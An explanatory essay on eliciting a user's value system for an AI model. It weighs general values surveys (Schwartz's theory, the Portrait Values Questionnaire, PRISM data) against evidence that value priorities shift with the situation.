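# Eliciting a user's value system for an AI assistant

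## What a value system is and where an assistant could learn it

People want different things from an AI assistant when it answers questions, edits text or gives advice. Value elicitation means finding out what a particular user cares about so that the assistant can act on it. The obvious method is to ask the user, though their general answers can seem to conflict with what they want in a particular task.

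Suppose a student tells her assistant that making her own decisions matters more to her than safety. This fits what she wants when she works on an essay, where she welcomes suggested edits but would resent a rewrite. Later she asks about taking a new painkiller alongside her prescribed tablets, but now she would rather the assistant press her to see a doctor than list options and leave the choice to her. She may have described her values badly, or they may be unchanged and the medication question may simply put more safety at stake. How the assistant should handle her next request depends on which explanation is right.

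### Values and preferences

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting and as a reason for acting, such as honesty or security. A preference ranks one option over another and may or may not rest on a value. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, arrange the terms by level. Values are the most general, they become goals in a particular situation, and preferences rank options in light of both. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, also separate values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. If the student learned that her two medicines were harmless together, she might well prefer the list, even though her values would not have changed.

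Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference is mathematically only an ordering of two options. That ordering can represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. It leaves out the reasons, which makes it hard to predict how someone would rank options they haven't encountered.

The problem is worse with revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses or rates highly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these mix values with impulse, habit and social pressure. The data look the same whether someone puts career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because the possible comparisons are endless. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher must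 already know which trade-offs bear on it, such as truth against kindness.

Much of the technical literature does not distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They judged that 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, while 9% started from principles. They found no definition or description of "values" in 79% of the papers.

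The choice of papers favours that result. The reviewers began with four heavily cited papers on training models from human preferences and feedback, then drew on papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, which will mostly use preferences. For such papers the 82% looks sound, since pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on the question behind it. The reviewers also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because annotators agreed on it only 51% of the time. McKinlay and colleagues reached a similar view from a database search that ran to November 2023, in which they found researchers using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably as targets for alignment.

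### Weights and grounding

A value system is a person's values together with the relative importance the person gives each. To compute with one, researchers need two kinds of number. A value weight says how much one value counts against the others for a given person. Grounding is the scoring of how far a particular action or answer serves a particular value. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in the way that is standard in this field, as a weighted sum. For a person j, an option x and m values:

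worth(j, x) = w(j, 1) × s(1, x) + w(j, 2) × s(2, x) + … + w(j, m) × s(m, x)

Here w(j, 1) is j's weight on the first value and s(1, x) is the option's score on it. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the student's weights are 0.6 for autonomy and 0.4 for safety, and that the assistant has two possible behaviours in each task, with these scores:

| Task | Behaviour | Autonomy | Safety | Total |
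|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Suggest edits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Essay | Rewrite it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Medication | List the options | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Medication | Urge a doctor's visit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

Suggesting edits scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and wins easily. In the medication question, the doctor's visit wins narrowly. Her preferred behaviour moves towards safety even though her weights are unchanged, because the two medication behaviours are 0.7 apart on safety and the two essay behaviours are only 0.1 apart. A survey that reported her weights as 0.6 and 0.4 would have been correct, but an assistant with only those two numbers could not have worked out what to do.

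The formula also assumes that values trade off linearly, at a fixed rate. For this student, a loss of 0.1 in autonomy always cancels a gain of 0.15 in safety, whatever the task and however little autonomy or safety is left. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption strict. Their example is a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A congested city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the slower motorway because the fuel it saves makes up for the lost time.

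They warn that such results depend on the units of the scores. In their own example, measuring fuel in a different unit could halve the sustainability scores. The same weights would then give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, so the driver would go through the city instead. A weight of 0.6 for autonomy therefore means very little until someone has fixed the scales for autonomy and safety.

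Some people do not trade their values against each other at a fixed rate. A user who insists that an assistant never hide a medical risk, whatever the gain elsewhere, is following a rule that such a rate describes badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people sometimes cannot rank two options. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it always produces a winner or an exact tie. They propose a three-step model that scores the options on each value separately, weighs the scores against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. The first step is still grounding, but a procedure that may leave some pairs unranked replaces the fixed weights. This model is probably closer to how people think, but it is harder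 to learn from a handful of answers, which helps explain why the weighted sum remains the usual tool.

### What a single choice leaves open

Suppose a second user asks the same medication question and prefers the list. His choice alone doesn't show whether he cares more about autonomy than the student does or shares her weights but scores the options differently. With the scores in the table, the list wins only if the weight on autonomy, w, is above 0.636, the point at which 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) equals 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w). With the student's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the list wins if its safety score rises from 0.2 to above 0.3, and a man who has managed his condition for ten years could easily score it that high.

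If he values autonomy highly, the assistant should leave more to him when he asks about his savings or his car, but if he merely thinks a list of medicines is fairly safe, his choice has no bearing on those questions.

Observing more choices can still leave a wide range of possible weights. Even if the scores in the table are exactly right, the student's preference for suggested edits shows only that her autonomy weight is above 0.143, and her preference for the doctor's visit shows only that it is below 0.636. Without agreed scores, even more explanations are possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an extreme case in which a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A liking for apples over oranges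 explains the purchases, but so does a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence.

One remedy is to ask about the grounding and the weights separately. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a procedure for groups in which each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which they prefer overall and, for each value, which serves that value better. The answers about single values determine the grounding, and the overall preferences then determine the weights. So far they have tried it only on simulated populations.

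The procedure also pools everyone's scores into one shared grounding. Its designers accept that individuals may understand a value differently, but they assume a near-consensus within a society and name medicine as a field that has one. That assumption looks doubtful for AI users. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's instructions for an ideal AI model and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Most of them wrote only words like "factual" or "accurate", but among those who explained what they meant, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted views that experts might reject. Two such people could put the same weight on truthfulness and still score the same answer in opposite ways.

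### Three sources of evidence

Surveys ask people to rate or rank what matters to them, either in life or in an AI system. The answers are their stated priorities.

In participatory design, the people a system affects help decide how it should behave, rather than only answering fixed questions. In a workshop or an interview, they can explain what "safety" would mean in the task at hand, which they can't do on a rating scale.

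Application data are the choices, ratings and conversations that people produce while using an assistant, or a close imitation of one. Yun and colleagues compared this source with a survey. Twenty people messaged a chatbot for a month. A language model then used the logs to predict how each person would answer a 57-item questionnaire on general values, and the participants also answered it themselves.

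It is hard to learn a user's values from any of the three. People struggle to express their values outside concrete examples, and their behaviour may reveal too little about those values, according to research that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed.

### The PRISM dataset

Comparing what people say with what they reward requires data on both from the same people. The main public source is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The team collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

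Participants began with a survey. They wrote a short text in their own words about how an AI model should behave, which the researchers liken to a constitution, and separately described their own values and guiding principles. They then moved sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The statements covered factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity, fit with the person's own values, and personalisation. The sliders recorded a number from 0 to 100 but did not display it, so that one answer would not anchor the next.

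Each participant then held conversations with the models, normally six. Two were on any subject, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial in their community or country. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the rating as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two replies to rate at each further turn. In total, participants held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 replies.

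After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening reply on the survey's attributes, except personalisation. They rated how well the reply had done on each attribute ("The response was well-written"), and then how much each had mattered in choosing it ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). Finally, they wrote free-text comments on the whole exchange.

This design comes close to measuring the parts of the weighted sum. The survey sliders resemble weights, the performance ratings resemble grounding scores, and the overall rating resembles an option's total worth. The fit is loose in three respects:

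- Nothing forces a trade-off on the survey sliders, and a participant can call everything important. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 37 people gave all seven of the recurring attributes the same rating.
- Participants scored only their favourite reply on each attribute. How they would have scored the replies they passed over is unknown, and the ambiguity between weights and grounding therefore remains.
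- The sliders ask about qualities of AI answers. Some of these, such as safety, are values in the full sense, but fluency is closer to a feature of good prose. What participants value in life appears only in their written self-descriptions.

PRISM's sample and setup also limit how far its findings generalise. The sample leans White, Western and educated, despite census-matched groups in Britain and the United States and quotas for other regions. The researchers steered four of every six conversations towards values and controversy, so the mix of topics differs from everyday use. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, and the models date from 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the study's age by bringing back 530 of the original participants two years later to judge newer models, some of which the researchers had trained on the participants'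 own earlier ratings.

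## The case for asking people about their values in general

Researchers who favour general surveys would ask what a person cares about in life, which is more basic than what PRISM's sliders measure, because the same few motives bear on very different requests. The European Social Survey (2023), a long-running study of public attitudes, makes this kind of argument for its own values scale. Most earlier studies had measured values with separate questions on areas such as religion, politics and work, which the survey's designers think gave a piecemeal picture. They wanted one instrument to measure the motives behind attitudes and behaviour in all these areas. An assistant has a similar need, because one person may ask it for help with both an essay and a mortgage, and nobody could write a questionnaire for every kind of request.

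### Schwartz's theory

The scale comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Security is a value because a person can pursue it at work, at home or at the doctor's, whereas a view on seat belts is an attitude because it concerns one kind of action.

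Schwartz derives values from needs that people have everywhere: to stay alive, to coordinate with others and to keep their groups going. His original theory has ten values, which he arranges in a circle. Nine of them fall into four broad groups:

| Group | Values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence and new experience |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint and stability |
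| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | One's own success and dominance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of others |

The tenth, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. For example, it separates personal safety from the safety of society.

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security at the expense of self-direction, and refusing does the reverse.

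The circle also implies that if a behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Where the structure holds, a user's answers about one value give some information about its neighbours and opposites, which a list of unrelated preferences would not.

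The student's two values, autonomy and safety, correspond to self-direction and security, which Schwartz places on opposing sides. He holds that values guide action when they are both relevant in the context and important to the person, so he does not expect the more important of the two to guide her every time. He also holds that people pursue competing values in different acts and settings. Security is hardly relevant when the student edits an essay, but it is when she mixes medicines. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a value trait, which is a value's general importance to a person, from a value state, which is its importance during one particular act.

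The relevance condition makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call a value irrelevant whenever it fails to predict an act. The theory can be tested only if researchers say beforehand which values are relevant to an act.

### The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire

One objection to asking people about their values is that the questions are too abstract, as they were in Schwartz's first questionnaire. It asked people to rate 57 terms such as "equality" and "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) acknowledge that it worked less well with adolescents and people with less education.

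The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes other people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. One portrait for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents answer on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" and never see the word "values". The method assumes only that people can recognise their values in someone else, even if they have never put them into words. The revised version has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values. According to Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), 90% of respondents finish it in four to eight minutes.

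Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Across the groups, the answers matched the predicted order of the 19 values around the circle. Fifteen values met the researchers' standard of reliability in the vast majority of groups, and two more did in most. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test on 9,590 people in China that also recovered the 19 values.

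These results are more encouraging for research on groups than for an assistant with one user. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how consistent the answers to the three portraits for a value are. By the usual formula, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.72), or about half, of the standard deviation between people. A user who is average on a value could easily score at the 70th percentile. Scores on the four broad groups of values draw on more portraits, so they should be more reliable but less specific.

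### Scoring against a person's own average

Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others keep to the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting a person's mean across all the portraits from their mean for each value. Suppose two users both average 5.0 on security. If one user's overall mean is 4.2, his centred score is 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8, so security matters more to him than most other things do. If the other user's overall mean is 5.3, her centred score is 5.0 − 5.3 = −0.3, so security comes below her average.

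Schwartz argues for centring because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's mean rating can also be informative. Someone who rates every value low may be less guided by values than other people. Centring discards this information and changes the results. In a pooled analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with the personality trait agreeableness at −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with uncentred ones. An assistant could avoid the dispute by using the centred scores to rank a user's values and the mean as a rough sign of how much weight she gives to values overall.

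Centred scores can be negative and value weights cannot, so a developer must choose a rule for converting one into the other. Suppose the student averages 5.0 on self-direction and 4.0 on security. Dividing each rating by their total gives autonomy a weight of 5/9, or 0.56. Another common rule, which applies the exponential function to the scores before dividing by their total, gives 0.73. With the grounding scores used earlier for the medication question, listing the options scores higher only when autonomy's weight is above 0.636. The same answers would therefore lead the assistant to urge a doctor's visit under the first rule and list the options under the second.

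Centring doesn't help when a person rates everything the same. The 37 PRISM participants who rated seven attributes identically would each get seven zeros. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, avoided such ceiling effects by showing people 21 sets of five values and making them choose the most and least important in each. Every pair of values appeared together once. The answers were fairly consistent, with 92% of respondents picking at least one value as most important in at least four of the five sets that included it. For an assistant that has to settle conflicts between values, this format looks better than ratings, although it cannot record that two values are both very important and equally so.

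### How long the scores last

A survey that someone fills in when they first open an assistant is useful only if the answers stay roughly true. Researchers usually check this by correlating two rounds of answers, which shows how consistently people keep their rank. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years for people whose lives had not changed much. Lake and colleagues found an average of 0.55 for values over two years among 2,875 Australians, compared with 0.75 for personality traits.

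These figures probably understate how stable values are. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports an average correlation in a Dutch panel of 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. If real change had caused the whole shortfall from a perfect correlation in the first year, and had continued at the same rate, the correlation would have been almost zero by 2020. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from measurement error or passing moods. As expected, broader scores are more stable. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two rounds for the four broad groups of values.

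Stability also depends on how much a value matters to someone. Lake and colleagues estimated the two-year correlation at different levels of importance. For power over resources, it was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Averaged over all 20 values in their survey, the correlation at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for personality traits. Benevolence and security did not clearly follow this pattern. An assistant could still reasonably rely on the values a user ranks highest for longer than the rest.

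Bardi and colleagues found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events. When one value rose, its neighbours rose slightly and its opposites fell. It would therefore make sense for an assistant to repeat the survey after a user emigrates or has a child, and perhaps every couple of years otherwise.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, tested whether people act on the values they report. They first chose behaviours that express each of ten values, then compared people's value scores with how often they did those things. Stimulation and tradition correlated strongly with the behaviours chosen for them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction correlated moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

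Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain the difference. Nearly everyone helps a friend or locks the door, whatever their private priorities, so differences in how much people value benevolence or security have little effect on behaviour. Norms may also distort the survey answers, since people like to present themselves as caring. The six-point scale allows for this by offering four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity, which better distinguishes between people who endorse a value. Centring removes a general tendency to agree, but neither method can remove a tendency to exaggerate benevolence in particular. The 2003 results suggest that the student's self-direction score is a better guide to what she does than her security score.

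Skimina and colleagues studied everyday acts that nobody had chosen with values in mind. They asked 703 people in Poland how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, such as washing dishes or buying a book, and gave them the revised questionnaire about two weeks later. Most correlations were weak. Among the highest were 0.37 between valuing tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television, and 0.32 between valuing independent thought and buying books. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 and averaged 0.32. That average is somewhat inflated because they picked the ten acts and measured the correlations in the same sample.

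Combining acts raises the correlation because a single act has many causes besides values. Whether the student accepts an edit tonight depends on her deadline, her mood and the quality of the edit. Over many evenings these influences tend to cancel out, while the effect of her values keeps pointing the same way. If each act correlates at r with a value, and the acts correlate at c with one another on average, then the total of k acts correlates with the value at

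r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

With r = 0.15, c = 0.1 and ten acts, the correlation is 0.34, more than double the 0.15 for one act. In this example, adding more acts cannot raise the correlation above 0.15/√0.1, or about 0.47, because the acts also share causes unrelated to the value.

Even the higher figure leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.15 means that someone who scores in the upper half on a value has about a 55% chance of being in the upper half on the behaviour. At 0.32, the chance is about 60%. A general survey can therefore make an assistant's defaults slightly better on average over hundreds of requests, but predictions based on it will often be wrong for a single request.

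Single acts are easier to predict from people's values when the situation brings those values into clear conflict. *Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996) describes an experiment in which 90 Israeli students divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner. The cooperative choice was to keep 2.5 shekels and give 2. The alternatives were to keep 3 and give 1, or to keep 2.5 and give nothing. The researchers predicted that benevolence would favour cooperation and power would work against it. Benevolence correlated with cooperation at 0.38, and power at −0.37. Of the 30 students who were high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other combinations.

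Six relevant values together accounted for 28% of the variation in choices, or about 23% after the usual correction for fitting six predictors to 90 people. However, the students had filled in the values survey just before playing, which may have strengthened the link between their values and their choices. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments on changing values, describes studies in which reminding people of a value made them more likely to act on it. The link may be weaker for an assistant's user, who may have answered the survey months before.

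In the same work, Schwartz reports that value scores correctly identified which of eight parties people voted for in 51% of a sample of 769 Israeli voters. Always guessing the largest party would have been right for about 40%. The comparison helps show how much a values profile adds to assuming that a user is like most people.

Later research suggests that the link between values and behaviour is stronger than average for the values people care about most. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the more important a value is to people, the more strongly it is related to their everyday behaviour. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same for behaviour one and two years later. For tradition, the two-year correlation was 0.66 around the 90th percentile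 of importance and 0.20 around the 10th. If this holds for requests to an assistant, a high score deserves more trust than a low one.

Most of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* warns that such studies may only connect two parts of a person's self-image, so even the weak to moderate correlations could be too high. The money game avoids this problem because the researchers observed people's choices directly, but it is one small experiment with students.

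### What a survey gives an assistant

The main advantage of a survey is that it can give an assistant information about a user before her first request. An assistant that learns only from her choices has none at that point, though the request may be about something important, such as her medicines. A few minutes of questions would provide a rough starting point, which later evidence could correct.

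The answers also cover areas of life that a user's early requests may not touch. Someone who has used the assistant only for code will have shown little about how much he values tradition or the welfare of strangers, but those values could matter when he asks for help with a funeral speech or a will.

Because everyone answers the same questions, developers can compare users and check whether an assistant serves some kinds of people worse than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that almost all the values mean the same thing across their 49 groups, which supports comparing how people rank their priorities. They did not expect the data to meet the stricter standard for comparing average scores, so a higher security score in one country than in another may reflect the translation or how people there tend to answer questionnaires.

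A survey profile is written in plain words, so users can dispute it. A user who reads that she puts conformity above self-direction can say that this is wrong, or that it was true of her old job. She would find it much harder to dispute numbers that a model inferred from her clicks. But her agreement with a profile is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because people can mean different things by the same value word.

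A fixed list may leave out something the user cares about. Schwartz answers that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey lacked, and that these fit the existing ten. That supports the claim that the list covers broad motives, but a value can fit under a broad heading and still deserve its own score. Lake and colleagues used a list of 20 values that included concern for animals, which the 19-value version does not score separately. Concern for animals was the most stable of the 20, with a two-year correlation of 0.75.

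Truthfulness is the more serious gap for an assistant. It isn't one of the 19 values, though about half of PRISM's participants asked for it in their written instructions. Schwartz's earlier survey counted "honest" as one of several signs of benevolence, along with "helpful" and "loyal", so a high benevolence score can't show whether a user wants blunt facts or kind encouragement. An assistant would need to ask a few separate questions about that.

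Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the questionnaire's instructions to ask about values at work or within the family.

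## The case that values depend on the situation

Some psychologists think the main fact about values is that their order varies with the situation, and that a general ranking is only an average over this variation. They argue that people reorder their values to suit each new situation. If they are right, a student who puts independence first when she edits an essay and safety first when she mixes medicines has described herself correctly both times. An assistant would then do better to find out what matters to her in the current task than to consult a profile she filled in months ago.

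### Reordering values for each decision

The idea goes back at least to 1976, when *Variability in value system priorities as decision‐making adaptation to situational differences* presented values as parts of a flexible system. In this theory, people create a value system for each situation they encounter, which helps them define the situation and choose what to do.

In 1996, Seligman and Katz developed the idea that people rank their values differently in different situations. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, recounts their example of someone who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. This person ranks the sanctity of the convict's life above the state's freedom to take it, but ranks a woman's free choice above the sanctity of life when the issue is abortion. With a single fixed ranking, the two positions would look inconsistent,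 because the person protects life in only one case.

Studies of such changes usually measure people's values twice, with a task in between. Seligman and Katz had people write an essay about the issue. If people then rank their values differently, they may have a separate ranking for that issue. But writing about a value may also make it seem more important for a while, much as the reminders did in the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed.

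The person in the abortion example may instead give life the same weight in abortion and the death penalty, but think that an execution harms it more than an early abortion does. To show that people reorder their values, researchers have to ask how important the values are in each situation, and ideally keep the options' consequences the same.

In *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas*, Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist (1994) had people rate the importance of values as guiding principles, both in their own lives and for the environment. The two sets of ratings were associated differently with people's responses to environmental dilemmas, so a survey's instructions can affect which values seem to matter for an issue.

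### An experiment with a mine

Heath tested the theory more directly by changing one situation a little at a time. She delivered questionnaires to 800 randomly chosen homes in Victoria, Canada, and got 211 usable responses. Residents first rated 28 values as guiding principles in their lives, including protecting the environment and pursuing economic development. They then read about a plan to open a provincial park to mining and imagined writing to a politician about it.

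Each resident judged eight versions of the story. The versions varied whether the resident's own interests favoured the mine or the park, whether people who mattered to the resident favoured one or the other, and whether the economic gain came at once and the damage gradually, or the reverse. After each version, the resident rated the importance of both values for this decision from 1 to 10. The averages were:

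| Feature of the story | Economic gain | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain comes first, damage later | 5.44 | 8.14 |
| Damage comes first, gain later | 4.90 | 8.44 |
| Own interests favour the mine | 5.38 | 8.16 |
| Own interests favour the park | 4.97 | 8.41 |
| Others favour the mine | 5.21 | No clear effect |
| Others favour the park | 5.13 | No clear effect |

The ratings changed with the situation, as the theory predicts, but not by much. Even when all three features switched from favouring the mine to favouring the park, the average for economic gain fell only from 5.65 to 4.59. The environment had a higher average than economic gain in all eight versions.

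Residents who had rated economic development highly in the general survey, and the environment lower, gave economic gain an average of 6.70 across the eight versions, while those with the opposite priorities gave it 3.57. This gap is about three times the largest effect of changing the story, so a developer could have predicted a resident's rating better from the survey than from the details of the mine.

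Self-interest and other people's opinions changed the importance of the environment only among residents who had given neither value a high general rating. Heath found a similar pattern in a second survey of 284 residents, where other people's views carried more weight because the decision was public. *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?* (Howes and Gifford, 2009), which seems to come from the same research, suggests that the gap between a person's ratings of two conflicting values may predict her judgement better than either rating alone. An assistant might therefore ask about the task mainly when a user's general scores on the relevant values are low or close together.

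Heath's results don't show whether the weights changed. A resident who says that the environment matters more "for this decision" when the damage is immediate may care about it as much as before but think more of it is at stake. Similarly, a story in which she stands to gain from the mine adds her own income as a consideration. The design may also have exaggerated the changes, since people who read eight nearly identical stories in a row can easily tell which details the researcher wants them to notice.

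### Value traits and value states

Schwartz's theory can accept all of this movement, because a person's value traits, which are general, can stay the same while her value states change from one act to the next. Skimina and colleagues propose a model that connects the two in three steps:

1. Something in the situation, such as a warning on a packet of tablets, activates a value.
2. The strength of the resulting state depends on the person's trait, so the same warning affects a cautious person more than a carefree one.
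3. The state then motivates the act.

On this account, a trait is a sensitivity to certain kinds of situation. Someone who values benevolence highly will notice more occasions for kindness and respond to them more strongly, but she won't always be kind.

Both sides of the dispute can use the model to measure how much states depend on traits and how much on the situation. A general survey should be enough for most tasks if traits largely determine states. But if the situation largely determines them, a survey will add little, because two users with very different profiles will want much the same thing from an assistant when, for example, they ask about medicines.

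### Asking people seven times a day

Skimina and colleagues measured value states in daily life. They recruited 374 people in Poland, who were mostly young and 79% women. For a week, a phone app prompted the participants at seven random times a day between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated nine values on a four-point scale by answering questions such as how important it had been to them to "avoid danger" or "enjoy yourself".

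The participants reported 13,873 acts. The researchers kept only the freely chosen ones, reasoning that imposed acts don't reflect a person's own values. For each value, they picked out the acts during which it had been unusually important, then grouped these acts into 88 kinds of activity. The table gives the leading value for some common activities, with its share of all that activity's strong links to values.

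| Activity | Leading value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Hedonism | 49% |
| Travelling by vehicle | Personal security | 44% |
| Preparing for school | Achievement | 43% |
| Cleaning and laundry | Care for family and friends | 36% |
| Cooking | Care for family and friends | 27% |
| Physical activity | Achievement | 20% |

Most of these links make sense, and they suggest that an activity gives some information about which values are involved. But it rarely identifies just one. In 14 of the 17 most common kinds of activity, people often named two or more values. Physical activity was linked to achievement, personal advantage, pleasure and safety in fairly similar proportions. Some activities were linked to values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Work, for example, was linked to both achievement and meeting other people's expectations. An assistant that knows only that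 a user wants a training plan can't tell whether she wants to win races or protect her back.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. The selection rule admitted 546 acts for hedonism and only 232 for independent thought, so hedonism may look more dominant than it was. Two of the questions also did not work as intended. The researchers meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to capture a desire for wealth and resources, but participants applied it to eating and sleeping. Participants linked "help someone you did not know" mainly to working, perhaps because they read it as doing what others expected of them.

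These results also don't measure how much any one person's priorities vary, because they pool acts from hundreds of people. Someone who thinks about danger all day would have supplied many of the acts linked to security. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring this, using a different analysis of the same data. The order of importance of values during everyday acts differed substantially from the order in people's general values, and the researchers concluded that value states depend more on situations than on the ranking of traits.

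That conclusion is plausible, but traits may still help tell users apart. Someone may care about her friends above everything and still spend most of the day on things unrelated to them. If nearly everyone does this, the average ranking of values will change between the survey and the app, even if the people who value friendship more than others do in general also value it more than others do at any given moment.

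The 2018 analysis also found that value states formed Schwartz's circle during chosen acts but not during imposed ones. Participants described 31% of their acts as imposed. People often use assistants for work that someone else has assigned, and an assistant may learn little about them from what they seem to value during such work.

An activity can also affect which values matter to a person while she does it. In the survey of everyday acts described earlier, people who ran or exercised more tended to value stimulation. But in the app data, more people named achievement or safety than stimulation as very important during exercise. Skimina and colleagues suggest that competition and the risk of injury bring achievement and safety to mind once someone has started. The values a user expresses during a task may therefore differ from the ones that led her to take it on.

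### Finding the values that belong to one context

All these studies start from a fixed list of values and measure how important they are in a given situation, but the list itself may be the wrong one. Schwartz's 19 values are not specific to medicines. A person with a chronic illness may care about keeping control of her treatment or not being a burden, which the list covers only under broad headings. Liscio and colleagues (2021) designed a method called Axies to find the values that matter in a single context.

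Axies starts with a large collection of texts in which people explain their opinions on a subject. Several annotators work through it separately. Software represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and always shows the annotator the text that differs most from the ones she has already read, so she sees a wide range of opinions without reading thousands of texts. When a text reveals a value that isn't on her list, she adds it with a name and some keywords. The annotators then combine their lists. The software finds the pairs of values with the most similar meanings, and the group decides whether to merge each pair or keep both values.

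Six annotators used the method to produce lists of values for two subjects, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then helped compare these lists with Schwartz's values. The new values were more specific to their contexts than Schwartz's and better suited to labelling people's opinions. The results did not depend on which annotators had applied the method.

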